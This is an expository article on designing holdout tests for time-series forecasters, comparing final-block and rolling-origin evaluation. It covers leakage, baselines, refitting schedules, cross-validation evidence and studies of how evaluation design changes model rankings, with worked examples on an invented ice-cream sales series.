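# Holdout Design for Evaluating Time-Series Forecasters: Final-Block Tests and Rolling-Origin Evaluation

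## Forecast origins, horizons and holdout tests

A time-series forecaster uses past values, such as monthly sales or hourly electricity load, to estimate later ones. It can be a one-line rule, a statistical model or a large neural network. To compare several forecasters, an analyst runs a holdout test, which means holding back part of the data, forecasting that part without using it, and measuring the errors. Most of the difficulty lies in deciding which dates to hold back, how many starting points to forecast them from, and whether to refit the model as new observations arrive. Two analysts with the same series, models and error formula can end up with different winners because they made these choices differently, and researchers do not always report what they chose.

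The definitions below use an invented series that is small enough to check by hand. It gives an ice-cream maker's monthly sales in thousands of litres.

| | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug | Sep | Oct | Nov | Dec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 30 | 31 | 36 | 42 | 49 | 56 | 62 | 61 | 55 | 48 | 44 | 41 |
| Year 2 | 35 | 37 | 41 | 48 | 55 | 61 | 68 | 67 | 61 | 55 | 50 | 46 |

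Sales peak in July, and sales in each month of year 2 are five to seven units higher than in the same month of year 1. Suppose the analyst fits models on the first twenty months, the training data, and keeps September to December of year 2 as test data.

### Why the test needs later data

A model's residuals, its errors on its own training data, usually understate the errors it will make on new data. With enough parameters, a model can fit its training data perfectly, as Hyndman and Athanasopoulos point out in their textbook section *Evaluating forecast accuracy*. In their Dow Jones share index example, a method that extends the average past change has a root mean squared error (the square root of the average squared error) of 22.5 on the data used for fitting and 22.7 on genuine one-day-ahead forecasts. The gap is small for this method, which estimates only one parameter, but the residuals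 of a neural network with millions of parameters can be almost useless as a guide to its errors on new data.

In most of machine learning, analysts pick test cases at random or use k-fold cross-validation, which divides the data at random into k parts and tests on each part in turn while training on the rest. On the sales series, a random draw might put May of year 2 in the test data and leave April and June in the training data. The model would then be interpolating, which is usually easier than forecasting, and it would be using a June figure that nobody had in May.

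Later data can also enter training in less obvious ways. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) demonstrated one in their survey of evaluation practice, *Forecast evaluation for data scientists*. They simulated a random walk, a series in which each value equals the previous one plus unpredictable noise, so no method can beat repeating the last known value except by luck. They forecast 20 steps ahead from 50 successive dates, using a model that first splits the series into slow and fast components. When they split only the data available at each date, the model's root mean squared error was 5.65, against 3.46 for repeating the last value. When they split the whole series beforehand, the model's error fell to 3.12, below the error from repeating the last value, because the slow components used for training contained information about the future.

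Random splits are sometimes valid. Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2022) argued from theory and simulation that k-fold cross-validation can be used when the model takes a fixed number of past values as its inputs, as is usual in machine learning. Each training case is then a self-contained row in a table, so the analyst can remove some rows without damaging the others. According to Hewamalage and colleagues, the model must leave no correlation between successive errors, and the result covers only stationary series, meaning those whose statistical behaviour does not change over time. The ice-cream maker's analyst would therefore have to remove the trend and the seasonal pattern first. Even then, a shuffled test cannot show how a forecaster copes with a change that arrives after its training data end.

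Analysts who tune a model need validation data as well as training and test data. They fit the candidate models on the training data, choose the one to use by comparing errors on the validation data, and use the test data only after the choice is final. On the sales series, the validation data could be May to August of year 2. The analyst would then refit the chosen model on all twenty months. If the test errors influence the choice, the test data have become validation data.

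### Origin, horizon and scored target

The forecast origin is the last date whose data a forecast may use. The horizon, written h, is the number of steps from the origin to the target date. With T for the origin, the forecast error is

e(T+h) = y(T+h) − ŷ(T+h | T),

the observed value minus the forecast for that date from data up to T. A forecast of December from the end of August has horizon 4; one from the end of November has horizon 1. These count as two scored targets, because a scored target is an observation at a given date *and* horizon on which the analyst counts an error. Hyndman, in *tsCV*, a function for the statistical language R, arranges multi-step errors in just this way, with one row per origin and one column per horizon.

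The forecast origin must match when the forecaster's data would have been available. Hewamalage and colleagues give the example of a one-day-ahead model whose inputs summarise the whole current day. It cannot run until midnight, so for staff who work from nine to five it is in effect a same-day model.

### Losses and baselines

A loss turns an error into a penalty, usually the absolute error, |e|, or the squared error, e². The mean absolute error is the average of |e| over all scored targets, and the root mean squared error is the square root of the average of e². Because of the squaring, a few large errors can dominate the root mean squared error. The two losses also favour different forecasts, since the median of the possible outcomes minimises the expected absolute error and the mean minimises the expected squared error. Hewamalage and colleagues rightly object to researchers who train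 only their own method on absolute error and then rank every method by it.

Both losses are in the units of the data, so averaging them across the ice cream and electricity series would be meaningless. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* (Hyndman and Koehler, 2006) proposed dividing each error by the average absolute error, on the training data, of one-step forecasts that repeat the previous value. For the sales series, that divisor is the average of 19 absolute month-to-month changes, 4.89, so an error of 6 becomes a scaled error of 1.23. A scaled error below 1 is smaller than the average error of those one-step forecasts in the training period. For seasonal data, *Evaluating forecast accuracy* offers the average absolute year-on-year change as the divisor. Here that is 5.625, and the same error becomes 1.07, so a scaled error is hard to interpret without knowing its divisor.

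Persistence, or the naive forecast, repeats the last known value. Its seasonal version, the seasonal-naive forecast, repeats the value from the same month a year earlier. Both require almost no computation, and a model that cannot beat them is of little use. At the end of August, persistence forecasts 67 for all four test months. The outcomes are 61, 55, 50 and 46, so the absolute errors are 6, 12, 17 and 21, with a mean of 14.0. The seasonal-naive forecasts are 55, 48, 44 and 41, with a mean absolute error of 6.0.

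The baseline a forecaster should have to beat depends on the data. For quarterly Australian beer production from 2008 to 2010, *Evaluating forecast accuracy* reports a root mean squared error of 62.7 for persistence and 14.3 for the seasonal-naive forecast, so beating persistence there would not show that a forecaster is good.

### Dates, origins and refitting

The seasonal-naive forecast is much more accurate than persistence in the ice-cream test, with a mean absolute error of 6.0 against 14.0. The ranking reverses if the analyst scores the same four months but moves the origin forward each time, forecasting September from August, October from September and so on, so that every horizon is one month. The persistence forecasts become 67, 61, 55 and 50, and their mean absolute error drops to 5.25. The seasonal-naive forecasts don't change, because the latest September on record is still that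 of year 1, and likewise for the other months.

Both results are correct. The first suits a firm that fixes its autumn production in August, and the second suits a firm that revises the plan every month. Armstrong (2001), in *Evaluating Forecasting Methods*, gives a principle for choosing between such results, which is that forecasters should ideally test a method in the situation where people will use it.

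The analyst must also decide whether to refit the model at each origin. The two baselines have nothing to fit, so this example uses a model with one parameter, which adds the average year-on-year rise to last year's value for the same month. At the end of August that rise is 5.625. The analyst can keep this number for all four forecasts or estimate it again at each origin. An expanding window uses all data up to the origin and gives 5.82 by the end of November. A sliding window uses only a fixed number of recent observations, and with twenty months it gives 6.0. The December forecasts are then 46.6 without refitting, 46.8 with the expanding window and 47.0 with the sliding window, while the actual value is 46. The choice makes little difference on a series this steady. After a jump in growth, the sliding window would catch up sooner, but its estimates would be based on fewer data.

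The mean absolute errors for September to December of year 2 come out as follows.

| Layout | Origins | Fits | Persistence | Seasonal naive | Seasonal naive plus rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-origin test | 1 | 1 | 14.0 | 6.0 | 0.69 |
| Fit-once test | 4 | 1 | 5.25 | 6.0 | 0.69 |
| Rolling-origin evaluation, expanding window | 4 | 4 | 5.25 | 6.0 | 0.68 |

An author who writes only that "the models were tested on a fixed final segment" could mean any row of this table, and most likely means one of the first two. In a single-origin test, one forecast path covers the whole block and no observation inside the block reaches the model. In a fit-once test the parameters stay frozen, but each new observation becomes an input to the next forecast. The third row shows that a rolling-origin evaluation can lie entirely inside the final block. "Final block" describes where the scored dates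 are, and "rolling origin" describes how the forecasts reach them, so the two are not alternatives. (An analyst could equally start the origins a year earlier and score many more dates.)

The established names add to the confusion because their meanings vary between papers. Bergmeir (2013), in *New Approaches in Time Series Forecasting*, calls the single-origin test "fixed origin" and the fit-once test "rolling origin update". Econometricians use "fixed" differently. West and McCracken (1995), in *Regression-Based Tests of Predictive Ability*, use it for a fit-once test, in which the analyst estimates the parameters once but keeps using later data to form the predictions. Their "recursive" scheme uses an expanding window and their "rolling" scheme uses a sliding one, so "rolling" may refer to the origin in one paper and to the training window in another.

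The effect on persistence also appears outside the invented ice cream example. On one monthly series with a yearly season, Hewamalage and colleagues found that persistence had a root mean squared error of 37.10 from a fixed origin and 31.23 from rolling origins. An exponential-smoothing model, which forecasts from weighted averages that favour recent data, scored 29.93. That is 7.17 lower than the fixed-origin error for persistence, but only 1.30 lower than the rolling-origin error. The difference between a model's error and its baseline's is therefore meaningful only if both are tested from the same origins.

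### How these choices came into the open

Forecasters used rolling origins long before the terminology was settled. Hewamalage and colleagues trace one of the first descriptions to a 1972 article by Armstrong and Grohman. Tashman (2000) gave a systematic account in *Out-of-sample tests of forecasting accuracy*. He observed that researchers had paid attention to the selection of series and to error measures but had never formally analysed how to run the test, which made accuracy studies hard to replicate and compare. He set out the options for splitting the series, fixing or rolling the origin, updating the inputs or re-estimating the coefficients, using fixed or rolling windows, and using one test period or several. For individual series, he recommended rolling origins, re-estimated coefficients and multiple test periods. He also found that few forecasting programs implemented such tests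 adequately.

That advice rests on two requirements, which Bergmeir calls adequacy and diversity. Adequacy means having enough forecasts at each horizon that matters, and diversity means that the measured error should not depend on special events in the series. A single-origin test on one series meets both requirements poorly. The ice-cream test, for example, has only one four-month-ahead forecast, for one December. Svetunkov (2025) warns in *Rolling Origin* that an outlier or a sudden shift in level at the wrong moment can then rank a poor model above a better one. Organisers of forecasting competitions often have to use a single origin, because they cannot reveal the test data while entrants are still forecasting, but they can spread the test over many series.

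In *On the use of cross-validation for time series predictor evaluation*, Bergmeir and Benítez described a divide between traditional forecasters, who reserved the end of each series for testing, and machine-learning users, who often cross-validated. The survey by Hewamalage and colleagues addresses the second group. Besides the warnings about leakage and the conditions for random splits, it gives evidence on missing baselines. Several neural-network papers had reported forecasts of daily exchange rates up to 720 days ahead without comparing them with persistence. At that horizon, persistence has a mean squared error of 0.817. Autoformer, one of the networks, had an error of 1.447 in its original paper and 1.552 in the rerun. The paper on another network, FiLM, reported 0.727, which would beat persistence, but five reruns of its published code gave values between 1.100 and 1.491. Rolling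 the origin would not have exposed these problems without the comparison with persistence.

The machine-learning practice described in the survey differs from Tashman's advice on refitting. Re-estimating at every origin is normal for exponential smoothing and other small statistical models, which take little time to fit. Users of larger machine-learning models mostly feed new observations into the fitted model and retrain it only occasionally, often when they detect that the process behind the data has changed. So "rolling origin" in a machine-learning paper often means that the model was fitted only once, and readers have to check the retraining schedule to find out.

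## Laying out the test: one final block or repeated origins

The retraining schedule determines what a test should estimate. A retailer that fits a model in December and uses it unchanged for a year needs the expected loss of that one fitted model. If the retailer instead refits every month, each model is used only briefly, so the retailer needs the average loss of the procedure (preprocessing, tuning and fitting) that turns the latest data into a new model.

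Write f_T for the model that the procedure produces from data up to date T, and ℓ for the loss. The two quantities are averages over future dates t:

- for one fitted model, the average of ℓ(y(t+h), f_T(t+h | t)), with T fixed;
- for the procedure, the average of ℓ(y(t+h), f_t(t+h | t)).

The model receives new observations as inputs in both cases, but its parameters change with t only in the second. A fit-once test estimates the first quantity, and a rolling-origin evaluation that refits at every origin estimates the second. In a single-origin test, t equals T, so its result cannot be used to distinguish the two.

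Neither test directly measures the error of the model that goes into use. After a final-block test, most analysts refit the winner on the complete series, so they deploy a model they never tested. A rolling-origin evaluation averages the errors of many fitted models, all trained on less data than the deployed one. This hardly matters with ten years of monthly data, but it can with three, and both tests will then tend to overstate the error.

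### The two procedures

For a final-block test:

1. Write down the forecast that the user needs: the horizons, the data available at the origin, the loss, and how often the user will refit.
2. Set aside the last T observations. In a single-origin test, T equals the longest horizon, H. In a fit-once test it can be longer, and for seasonal data it should cover at least a full year.
3. Use only the earlier observations to fit the preprocessing, tune the candidates and estimate their parameters. Take any validation data from the end of this earlier part.
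4. Freeze the models. In a single-origin test, issue one path of forecasts for horizons 1 to H. In a fit-once test, go through the block date by date, add each new observation to the inputs and forecast again.
5. Score every model and baseline on the same targets, and keep the errors for different horizons apart.

For a rolling-origin evaluation:

1. Write down the same facts about the user's forecast, then choose the length of the test period T, the longest horizon H and the stride s, which is the number of steps between origins.
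2. Put the first origin just before the test period, and check that the data up to that date are enough to fit every candidate.
3. At each origin, remove everything that was not yet available. If a refit is due, rerun the preprocessing, tuning and fitting on what remains. Otherwise keep the latest fitted model and update its inputs.
4. Forecast horizons 1 to H. Save one row per forecast, with the origin, the horizon, the target date, the date of the last fit and the forecast itself.
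5. Move the origin forward by s and repeat until fewer than H observations remain.
6. Add the outcomes to the saved rows and average the loss at each horizon over the origins. Average over horizons only if the user needs a single number.

The saved rows are worth storing because anyone who has them can recompute the comparison for another loss, horizon or span of dates without refitting the models.

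### Counting origins and errors

A test period of T observations has room for

K = floor((T − H) / s) + 1

origins with a full path of H forecasts, where "floor" means rounding down. Take 120 months of data, from January of year 1 to December of year 10, and a longest horizon of 12 months. A single-origin test has T = 12, so K = 1 and there are 12 errors, one at each horizon. If the analyst instead moves the origin monthly through the last 36 months, K = (36 − 12)/1 + 1 = 25. The origins run from month 84 to month 108, and there are 25 × 12 = 300 errors.

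This is much less than 25 times the evidence. All 300 errors concern the same 36 months, which have room for only three non-overlapping 12-month paths. A slump in month 100 would affect twelve of the errors, because twelve origins have a forecast for that month.

The dates also carry unequal weight. Months 85 and 120 have one error each, while months 96 to 109 have twelve each, so 14 of the 36 months supply 168 of the 300 errors. The horizons also cover different dates, with one-month-ahead errors coming from months 85 to 109 and twelve-month-ahead errors from months 96 to 120. If the last year was turbulent, the long horizons will look worse partly for that reason. To measure how fast a model's accuracy declines with the horizon, an analyst should compare horizons only on months 96 to 109, which all twelve horizons cover.

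The evaluation can also continue past month 108 with shorter and shorter paths. That adds 66 errors and raises the number of one-month-ahead errors from 25 to 36, but the number of twelve-month-ahead errors stays at 25.

A longer stride saves computing time. For the same 36 months, the options look like this.

| Stride (months) | Origins | Errors | Calendar months of the origins |
|---|---|---|---|
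| 1 | 25 | 300 | all twelve |
| 3 | 9 | 108 | March, June, September, December |
| 5 | 5 | 60 | March, May, August, October, December |
| 6 | 5 | 60 | June, December |
| 12 | 3 | 36 | December |

With a stride of 12, every one-month-ahead forecast is for January and every seven-month-ahead forecast is for July, so the analyst can't tell whether the horizon or the month makes a forecast difficult. This doesn't matter if the firm plans only once a year, in December. For a firm that forecasts all year round, a stride of 5 is better than a stride of 6 and takes the same amount of computation. Because 5 doesn't divide 24 evenly, starting at month 84 would leave the last four months unscored. Counting the origins back from month 108 leaves out the four oldest months instead.

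Under this schedule, an expanding window increases the training data from 84 to 108 months over the test, so a model that needs a lot of data may improve simply because it has more. A sliding window of 84 months removes that effect, but it is the wrong choice if the user will train on all available data, because the test would then understate the benefit of the extra history.

### What less frequent refitting costs

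If the analyst refits at every r-th origin, each candidate needs floor((K − 1)/r) + 1 fits. For 25 monthly origins, that means 25 fits with monthly refitting, 9 with quarterly and 3 with yearly. Tuning multiplies the number of training runs. Ten candidates with 20 settings each need 200 runs to tune once and 5,000 to tune afresh at all 25 origins.

Two retail studies measured how much accuracy a forecaster loses by refitting less often. Zanotti (2025), in *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, tested ten global models, which learn one set of parameters from all the series in a dataset. Five were linear or tree-based models and five were neural networks. One dataset held daily sales of 28,298 product-and-store combinations at Walmart, from a forecasting competition called M5, and the other held weekly sales of 15,053 products from online sellers, from a 2024 competition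 called VN1. (Two of the slower models ran only on the weekly data.)

Zanotti kept the last year of each dataset for testing, used an expanding window and moved the origin one step at a time. Horizons ran up to 28 days for the daily data and 13 weeks for the weekly data, so the formula above gives 337 daily origins and 40 weekly ones. Each model was tested under ten refitting schedules, from refitting every week to fitting once for the whole year.

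For most models, the refitting schedule hardly mattered. Even with a single fit, the scaled root mean squared error was less than 5 percent higher than with weekly refitting, and on the VN1 data less frequent refitting often lowered it. Quantile forecasts, which retailers use to decide how much safety stock to hold, were more sensitive to the schedule on the daily data, but lost no more than 5 or 6 percent in accuracy.

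Refitting every second week roughly halved the computing time, monthly refitting often cut it by 75 percent, and a single fit cut it by about 90 percent. For the neural networks on the daily data, however, the reduction levelled off near 50 percent. Zanotti estimated that daily forecasting for a retailer of Walmart's size would cost about $750,000 in computing with weekly refits and about $250,000 with a single fit.

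Demand in both datasets was fairly stable over the test year, which Zanotti gives as the likely reason for these results. A single fit would presumably do much worse across a break such as the start of a pandemic. The study also took many of its model settings from top competition entries, whose developers had probably worked with data from much of the same test year, so the reported errors may be too low. This should affect the comparison between schedules less, because every schedule used the same settings.

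The second study, *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (Zanotti, 2025), added daily series from M4, an earlier competition that covered finance, economics, industry and other fields. It also added two local methods, exponential smoothing and ARIMA, which estimate separate parameters for each series. ARIMA is a family of linear models that use past values and past errors. The global models again lost less than 5 percent in point accuracy without refitting. The local methods became steadily less accurate as the time between refits grew.

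This largely reconciles Tashman's advice to re-estimate at every origin with the machine-learning habit of fitting once. Tashman wrote about methods for individual series, where a few new observations can change the parameters noticeably, whereas in a global model the same observations are a tiny part of the training data.

The safest schedule for a test is the one that the user will follow in practice. If that takes too much computation, the Zanotti results suggest that an analyst can refit a global model monthly instead of weekly with nearly the same error, as long as the series are stable. The analyst should not extend this shortcut to exponential smoothing. If the user would refit it weekly but the test fits it only once, the test will overstate the method's error and may unfairly rank a global model ahead of it.

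### Keeping later data out at every origin

Cutting the data at the origin is simple when the target is the next value, but mistakes are more common when the target spans several dates. Suppose a model predicts total sales over the next three months, using a table with one row for each month t and a target equal to the sum of sales in months t+1 to t+3. At origin 84, the target for row 82 includes sales from month 85, and the target for row 83 includes sales from months 85 and 86. Both rows are dated before the origin, so a split by row date leaves them in the training data, even though sales for months 85 and 86 were not yet known.

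The analyst has to drop both rows, which leaves a gap between the last training row and the row used for the forecast. When targets reach H steps ahead, the gap is H − 1 rows. The same rule applies to a model that predicts only the value twelve months ahead. At origin 84, its last usable training row is month 72, because that row's target is month 84.

A wider gap makes sense if the figures arrive late. For example, if the firm learns each month's sales two months afterwards, the training data must end two months earlier at every origin. If the figures arrive on time, a wider gap mostly throws away the most recent training data.

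Preprocessing needs the same care because much of it depends on estimates or choices made from the data, such as the scaling mean, seasonal factors, replacements for missing observations, the outlier cut-off and the choice of input variables. The analyst must recompute all of these at each refit, using only data up to the origin. The random-walk simulation by Hewamalage and colleagues showed how far the error can fall when a model decomposes the whole series first.

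Estimating even one parameter with test data can visibly lower the measured error. In the ice-cream series, the average year-on-year rise was 5.625 at the end of August of year 2. An analyst who estimates that rise from the whole series before splitting it will get 5.75, because the average then includes the four test months. The mean absolute error for September to December falls from 0.688 to 0.625, a 9 percent improvement that would not be available to someone forecasting in August.

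An evaluator can catch most leaks by picking an origin, replacing every later value in the raw data with nonsense, and rerunning the whole program with the same random seed. If the forecasts from that origin change at all, some step is using later data.

### When each layout is worth its cost

A final block is practical because it needs only one fit per candidate. If a network takes a week to train, refitting it at 25 origins takes almost half a year on the same machine, and few teams will do that for a comparison.

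The final block is also more recent. In the 120-month example, the average scored target lies 5.5 months before the end of the data in the single-origin test and 17.5 months before it in the rolling-origin evaluation. If a competitor entered the market 15 months ago, most of the rolling-origin errors come from months before the market changed. An analyst who knows about such a change should give the recent errors more attention, however many older ones there are.

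Contest organisers have to keep the test data secret, so they could move the origin only by releasing those data in stages and collecting new forecasts each time. That lengthens the contest and makes more work for entrants. Secrecy is also useful inside a company, where a block that nobody has looked at can serve as a final check on a model the team has already chosen.

A single-origin test gives only one error per horizon, so a large error at twelve months could mean that the model is poor at that horizon or just that one December was unusual. The rolling-origin evaluation has 25 errors at that horizon, from origins in every calendar month, and they reflect any promotions, strikes or heatwaves over three years. The evaluation also shows whether one model is better for the next quarter and another for the next year, which an average over a single path can hide.

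A fit-once test also has many origins, but its result can depend heavily on where the block begins. Using series recorded at many locations, Oliveira and colleagues found in *Evaluation Procedures for Forecasting with Spatio-Temporal Data* that estimates from tests on later data can be very sensitive to the size of the test set.

With a long enough series, an analyst can use both layouts. In the 120-month example, the team could compare its candidates from 25 monthly origins between months 72 and 96, using months 73 to 108 as targets. It would then choose a model, refit it on 108 months and run a single-origin test on the last twelve. Using both layouts leaves the first fit with 72 months of data instead of 84. The final test produces only one path of twelve errors, so it cannot decide between models with similar accuracy, but it can reveal a gross failure, such as a leak in the development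 code or a recent change that the model can't handle.

### Which layout best predicts later error

Several studies have tested how closely each layout's error estimate matches the error the model later makes. They usually test cross-validation too, because it uses every observation for both training and testing. Unlike ordinary cross-validation, which shuffles the observations, blocked cross-validation cuts the series into consecutive blocks and tests on each in turn. This preserves the order within each block, but the model still trains on blocks that come after the test block. Another variant also removes the observations next to the test block from the training data.

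Shuffled cross-validation requires a model with uncorrelated errors. According to Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo's *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series* (2018), a flexible model can meet this condition if it contains a more suitable model as a special case. For example, a model that uses five past values as inputs can represent a process that depends on only three.

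Lusompa (2025), in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation*, objects that this condition is not enough. Split an observation into a predictable part μ and an unpredictable part ε, and let m be the prediction from a model fitted without that observation. The squared error is

(μ + ε − m)² = ε² + 2(μ − m)ε + (μ − m)².

The first term is the same for every model, and the last is the one the analyst wants to compare. The middle term does no harm if it averages zero, as it does with independent data, where an omitted ε has no influence on m. In a time series, its average is generally not zero. Suppose each month's value is a fixed fraction of the previous month's value plus ε. Leaving out the row for March does not remove March's ε from the training data, because March's value is the input in the row for April and affects every later value. The estimated fraction, and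 therefore m, depends on the ε that the analyst meant to leave out. The resulting bias can differ between models, so it can change their ranking.

The algebra is convincing, but its practical importance is hard to judge. Lusompa notes that the bias disappears as the series gets longer but gives no figures for its size in short series. The last observation in the series is an exception, because all the training data come before it and the middle term therefore averages zero. A rolling-origin evaluation puts every scored target after its training data, so the same argument suggests that it avoids this bias, but it has to use smaller training sets to do so.

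Even so, early experiments favoured cross-validation. Bergmeir and Benítez found in 2012 that it estimated a model's error on stationary series more accurately than a single final block did. They saw no practical harm from shuffling but recommended blocked cross-validation. Bergmeir, Costantini and Benítez, in *On the usefulness of cross-validation for directional forecast evaluation*, also argued for blocked cross-validation when forecasting only whether a series will rise or fall, because it makes full use of the data. In the 2018 paper's simulation of 1,000 series of 200 values from each of three stationary processes, cross-validation was again more accurate as long as the model suited the data.

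Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2019), in *Evaluating time series forecasting models*, made two fair objections to this evidence. First, the earlier experiments compared an average over several folds with the result from one final block, although an analyst can repeat the final-block test at other dates. Second, most of the series were artificial, and all were stationary.

In their own experiment, they used each method to estimate a forecasting model's error from the first 70 percent of a series. They then refitted the model on that whole 70 percent and measured its actual error on the remaining 30 percent. They ranked the methods on each series by how close their estimates were to the actual error. All forecasts were one step ahead, and the main model was a rule-based regression on past values.

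They compared eleven methods, four of which were kinds of cross-validation. "Holdout" fitted the model once and tested it on the last 30 percent of the available data. "Repeated holdout" fitted the model once for each of ten random dates, using a training window of fixed length, and tested it from that date. The other five were forms of rolling-origin evaluation, which the paper calls "prequential". Two refitted the model after every observation, and three cut the series into ten blocks and refitted after every block.

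On the artificial series, Cerqueira and colleagues largely reproduced the earlier findings. They used the same three kinds of process, with 1,000 series of 200 values each. Cross-validation generally beat the single holdout, while the performance of the rolling-origin methods varied widely with the process. Their three block versions had the best average ranks on a process that depends on its last three values, but the rolling-origin methods had the worst average ranks on a process driven by the latest two random shocks.

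On 62 real series, by contrast, mostly half-hourly, hourly or daily, repeated holdout and the single holdout had the best average ranks. An earlier version of the work, *A Comparative Study of Performance Estimation Methods for Time Series Forecasting* (Cerqueira, Torgo and colleagues, 2017), had reached the same broad conclusion from 53 real series. The final version, published in 2020, used 174 real series with at least 500 observations each and changed some of the details.

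| | 62 real series (2019) | 174 real series (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary / non-stationary | 31 / 31 | 97 / 77 |
| Best average rank, stationary | shuffled cross-validation, then repeated holdout | blocked cross-validation |
| Best average rank, non-stationary | single and repeated holdout | repeated holdout, then blocked cross-validation |
| Shuffled cross-validation, non-stationary | among the worst | worst |

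Shuffled cross-validation did well on stationary series in the smaller sample, but in the larger one the unblocked kinds ranked last even on those series. Repeated holdout kept its advantage on non-stationary series in the larger sample. It also beat the single holdout there on both kinds of series, which is the most direct evidence here for testing from more than one date. However, the ranks varied widely from series to series, and no method was best on all of them.

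In the 2020 comparison, the rolling-origin method that gave the most accurate estimates refitted the model after each block, using an expanding window. Using a sliding window instead made the estimates less accurate, as did leaving an empty block between the training and test data. The empty block's effect is unsurprising, because one-step targets do not overlap and the gap only removed recent training data.

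In the 2020 experiment, the two methods that refitted after every observation tended to underestimate the later error. This may be due more to the benchmark than to the methods. The experimenters measured the later error by fitting a model once and testing it on the last 30 percent of the series without updating it. Refitting after every observation estimates the error of a model that is updated as new data arrive, which should be lower on a changing series. The two methods might have ranked higher if the experimenters had also refitted the model during the last 30 percent.

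These experiments offer only partial guidance for a test like the 120-month example. They support using several test periods instead of one when conditions change, and they make blocked cross-validation a reasonable choice for one-step forecasts of a stationary series. However, they include no twelve-month forecast paths. They also rank evaluation methods by how well they estimate one model's error, which is a separate problem from choosing among models. A method that misestimates every candidate's error by the same amount can still pick the best model. *Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting* (2021) examines this selection problem.

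## Checking whether the ranking depends on the design

An analyst who only has to choose a model can check whether another reasonable test would choose the same one, without working out how accurate each error estimate is. This means running both tests on the same candidates and comparing the rankings. Two 2026 studies did this for air pollution forecasts. The first reported a reversed ranking at one monitoring station, and the second tested for the same effect at hundreds of stations.

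### The reversal in Elche

*Rolling-Origin Validation Reverses Model Rankings in Multi-Step PM10 Forecasting* (García Crespi, Yubero Funes and Alfosea Simón, 2026) forecasts the daily concentration of PM10, airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across, in Elche, Spain. It compares persistence with SARIMA and XGBoost at horizons of one to seven days. SARIMA is ARIMA with seasonal terms, here for the weekly cycle, and XGBoost adds up the outputs of many small decision trees.

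Their measure is skill relative to persistence:

skill = 1 − RMSE(model) / RMSE(persistence),

where RMSE is the root mean squared error. A skill of 0.2 means that the model's error is 20 percent lower than that of persistence. A negative skill means that it is higher.

The final-block test used data from 2017 to 2022 to train XGBoost and 325 days of 2023 to score it. The rolling-origin evaluation started with 2017 to 2019 as training data and moved forward month by month from 2020 through 2023, which gave 47 usable months. XGBoost was refitted every month on an expanding window, while SARIMA kept fixed parameters and only took in the new observations.

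| Test | Scored dates | XGBoost skill | SARIMA skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final block | 2023 | 0.231 to 0.299 across the seven horizons | not reported |
| Rolling origin | 2020–2023 | −0.192 at one day, near zero at two to four days, 0.067 to 0.137 at five to seven days | 0.027 at one day, rising to 0.203 at six days |

In the rolling-origin evaluation, SARIMA beat XGBoost at every horizon. At the one-day horizon, XGBoost failed to beat persistence in 34 of the 47 months. García Crespi and colleagues call this a reversal of the ranking.

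However, the paper gives no SARIMA score for 2023, so SARIMA may have beaten XGBoost on the final block too. The only ranking known to have changed is that of XGBoost and persistence at short horizons, and the design is only one possible reason. The two tests cover different years, with 2023 making up only about a quarter of the rolling-origin evaluation. XGBoost may have forecast well in 2023 and poorly in 2020, when it had only three years of patchy training data. The experimenters could have separated these explanations without fitting another model, by averaging the rolling-origin errors for 2023 alone.

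The averaging method may also affect the ranking. The results section refers to mean and median skill across months, which gives a calm month as much weight as one with a Saharan dust storm. Suppose persistence has an RMSE of 2 in a calm month and 10 in a dusty one, and a model has 3 and 7. The model's monthly skills are −0.5 and 0.3, with a mean of −0.1, but pooling the squared errors of both months first gives a skill of 0.25. The pseudocode in the paper's appendix pools the errors, so it is unclear which calculation produced the published figures.

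The pseudocode also gives persistence the observation for day t at each origin, but gives the models data only up to day t − 1. If the program worked this way, persistence had an extra day of data. That advantage would be greatest one day ahead, where XGBoost did worst.

### A score for how far a ranking moves

Monahan and da Silva (2026), in *Quantifying Protocol-Induced Uncertainty in Comparative Predictive-Model Evaluation*, took the Elche result as their starting point. To study many stations, they needed a number for the distance between two rankings, and they based it on Kendall's tau. For each pair of models, check whether the two designs put the same model ahead. If they do, the pair is concordant, and if they disagree, it is discordant. Then

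τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all pairs,

and the displacement score is the average of 1 − τ over the horizons. The score is 0 for identical rankings and 2 if every pair has changed order. Two unrelated random rankings score 1 on average.

Suppose a fit-once test ranks XGBoost first, SARIMA second and persistence third at all seven horizons, and a rolling-origin evaluation gives the same ranking at five of them. At the one-day horizon, the rolling-origin evaluation puts SARIMA ahead of XGBoost. One of the three pairs is discordant, so τ = (2 − 1)/3 and 1 − τ = 0.667. At the two-day horizon, it reverses the whole order, so 1 − τ = 2. The displacement score is (0.667 + 2 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0)/7 = 0.381.

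The score treats all pairs alike, so an exchange between the two worst models counts as much as one between the two best. Monahan and da Silva therefore also counted winner swaps. They counted one at a station if the designs disagreed on the best model at four or more of the seven horizons. The example has no winner swap because the designs disagree on the best model at only two horizons.

### Hundreds of stations with identical targets

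The main comparison covered 425 European stations away from heavy traffic and industry, and 365 stations in the United States. The candidates were again persistence, SARIMA and XGBoost. One design, the static split, fitted each model once, on the first 75 percent of the history before the last two years of data. The other refitted the models every month. In both designs, forecasts started at the beginning of each month in those two years, so each station had about 24 scored targets per horizon.

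Any change to an evaluation is likely to shift the results somewhat, so Monahan and da Silva also measured the effect of small changes within each design. In the static split, they moved the end of the training data by one and three months in either direction. In the rolling-origin evaluation, they moved the monthly refits by fifteen days. They refitted every model after each change and kept the scored targets the same.

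| Comparison | Displacement, Europe | Displacement, US | Winner swaps, Europe | Winner swaps, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static split against rolling origin | 0.801 | 0.772 | 35.3% | 31.5% |
| Rolling origin, refits moved by 15 days | 0.230 | 0.237 | 4.9% | 6.3% |
| Static split, end of training moved | 0.072 | 0.065 | 0.8% | 1.2% |

With three models, a displacement of 0.801 means that the designs order an average of 1.2 of the three pairs differently at each horizon. Moving the refits, the larger of the two small changes, reorders an average of only 0.35 pairs, so switching designs changes the ranking about 3.5 times as much.

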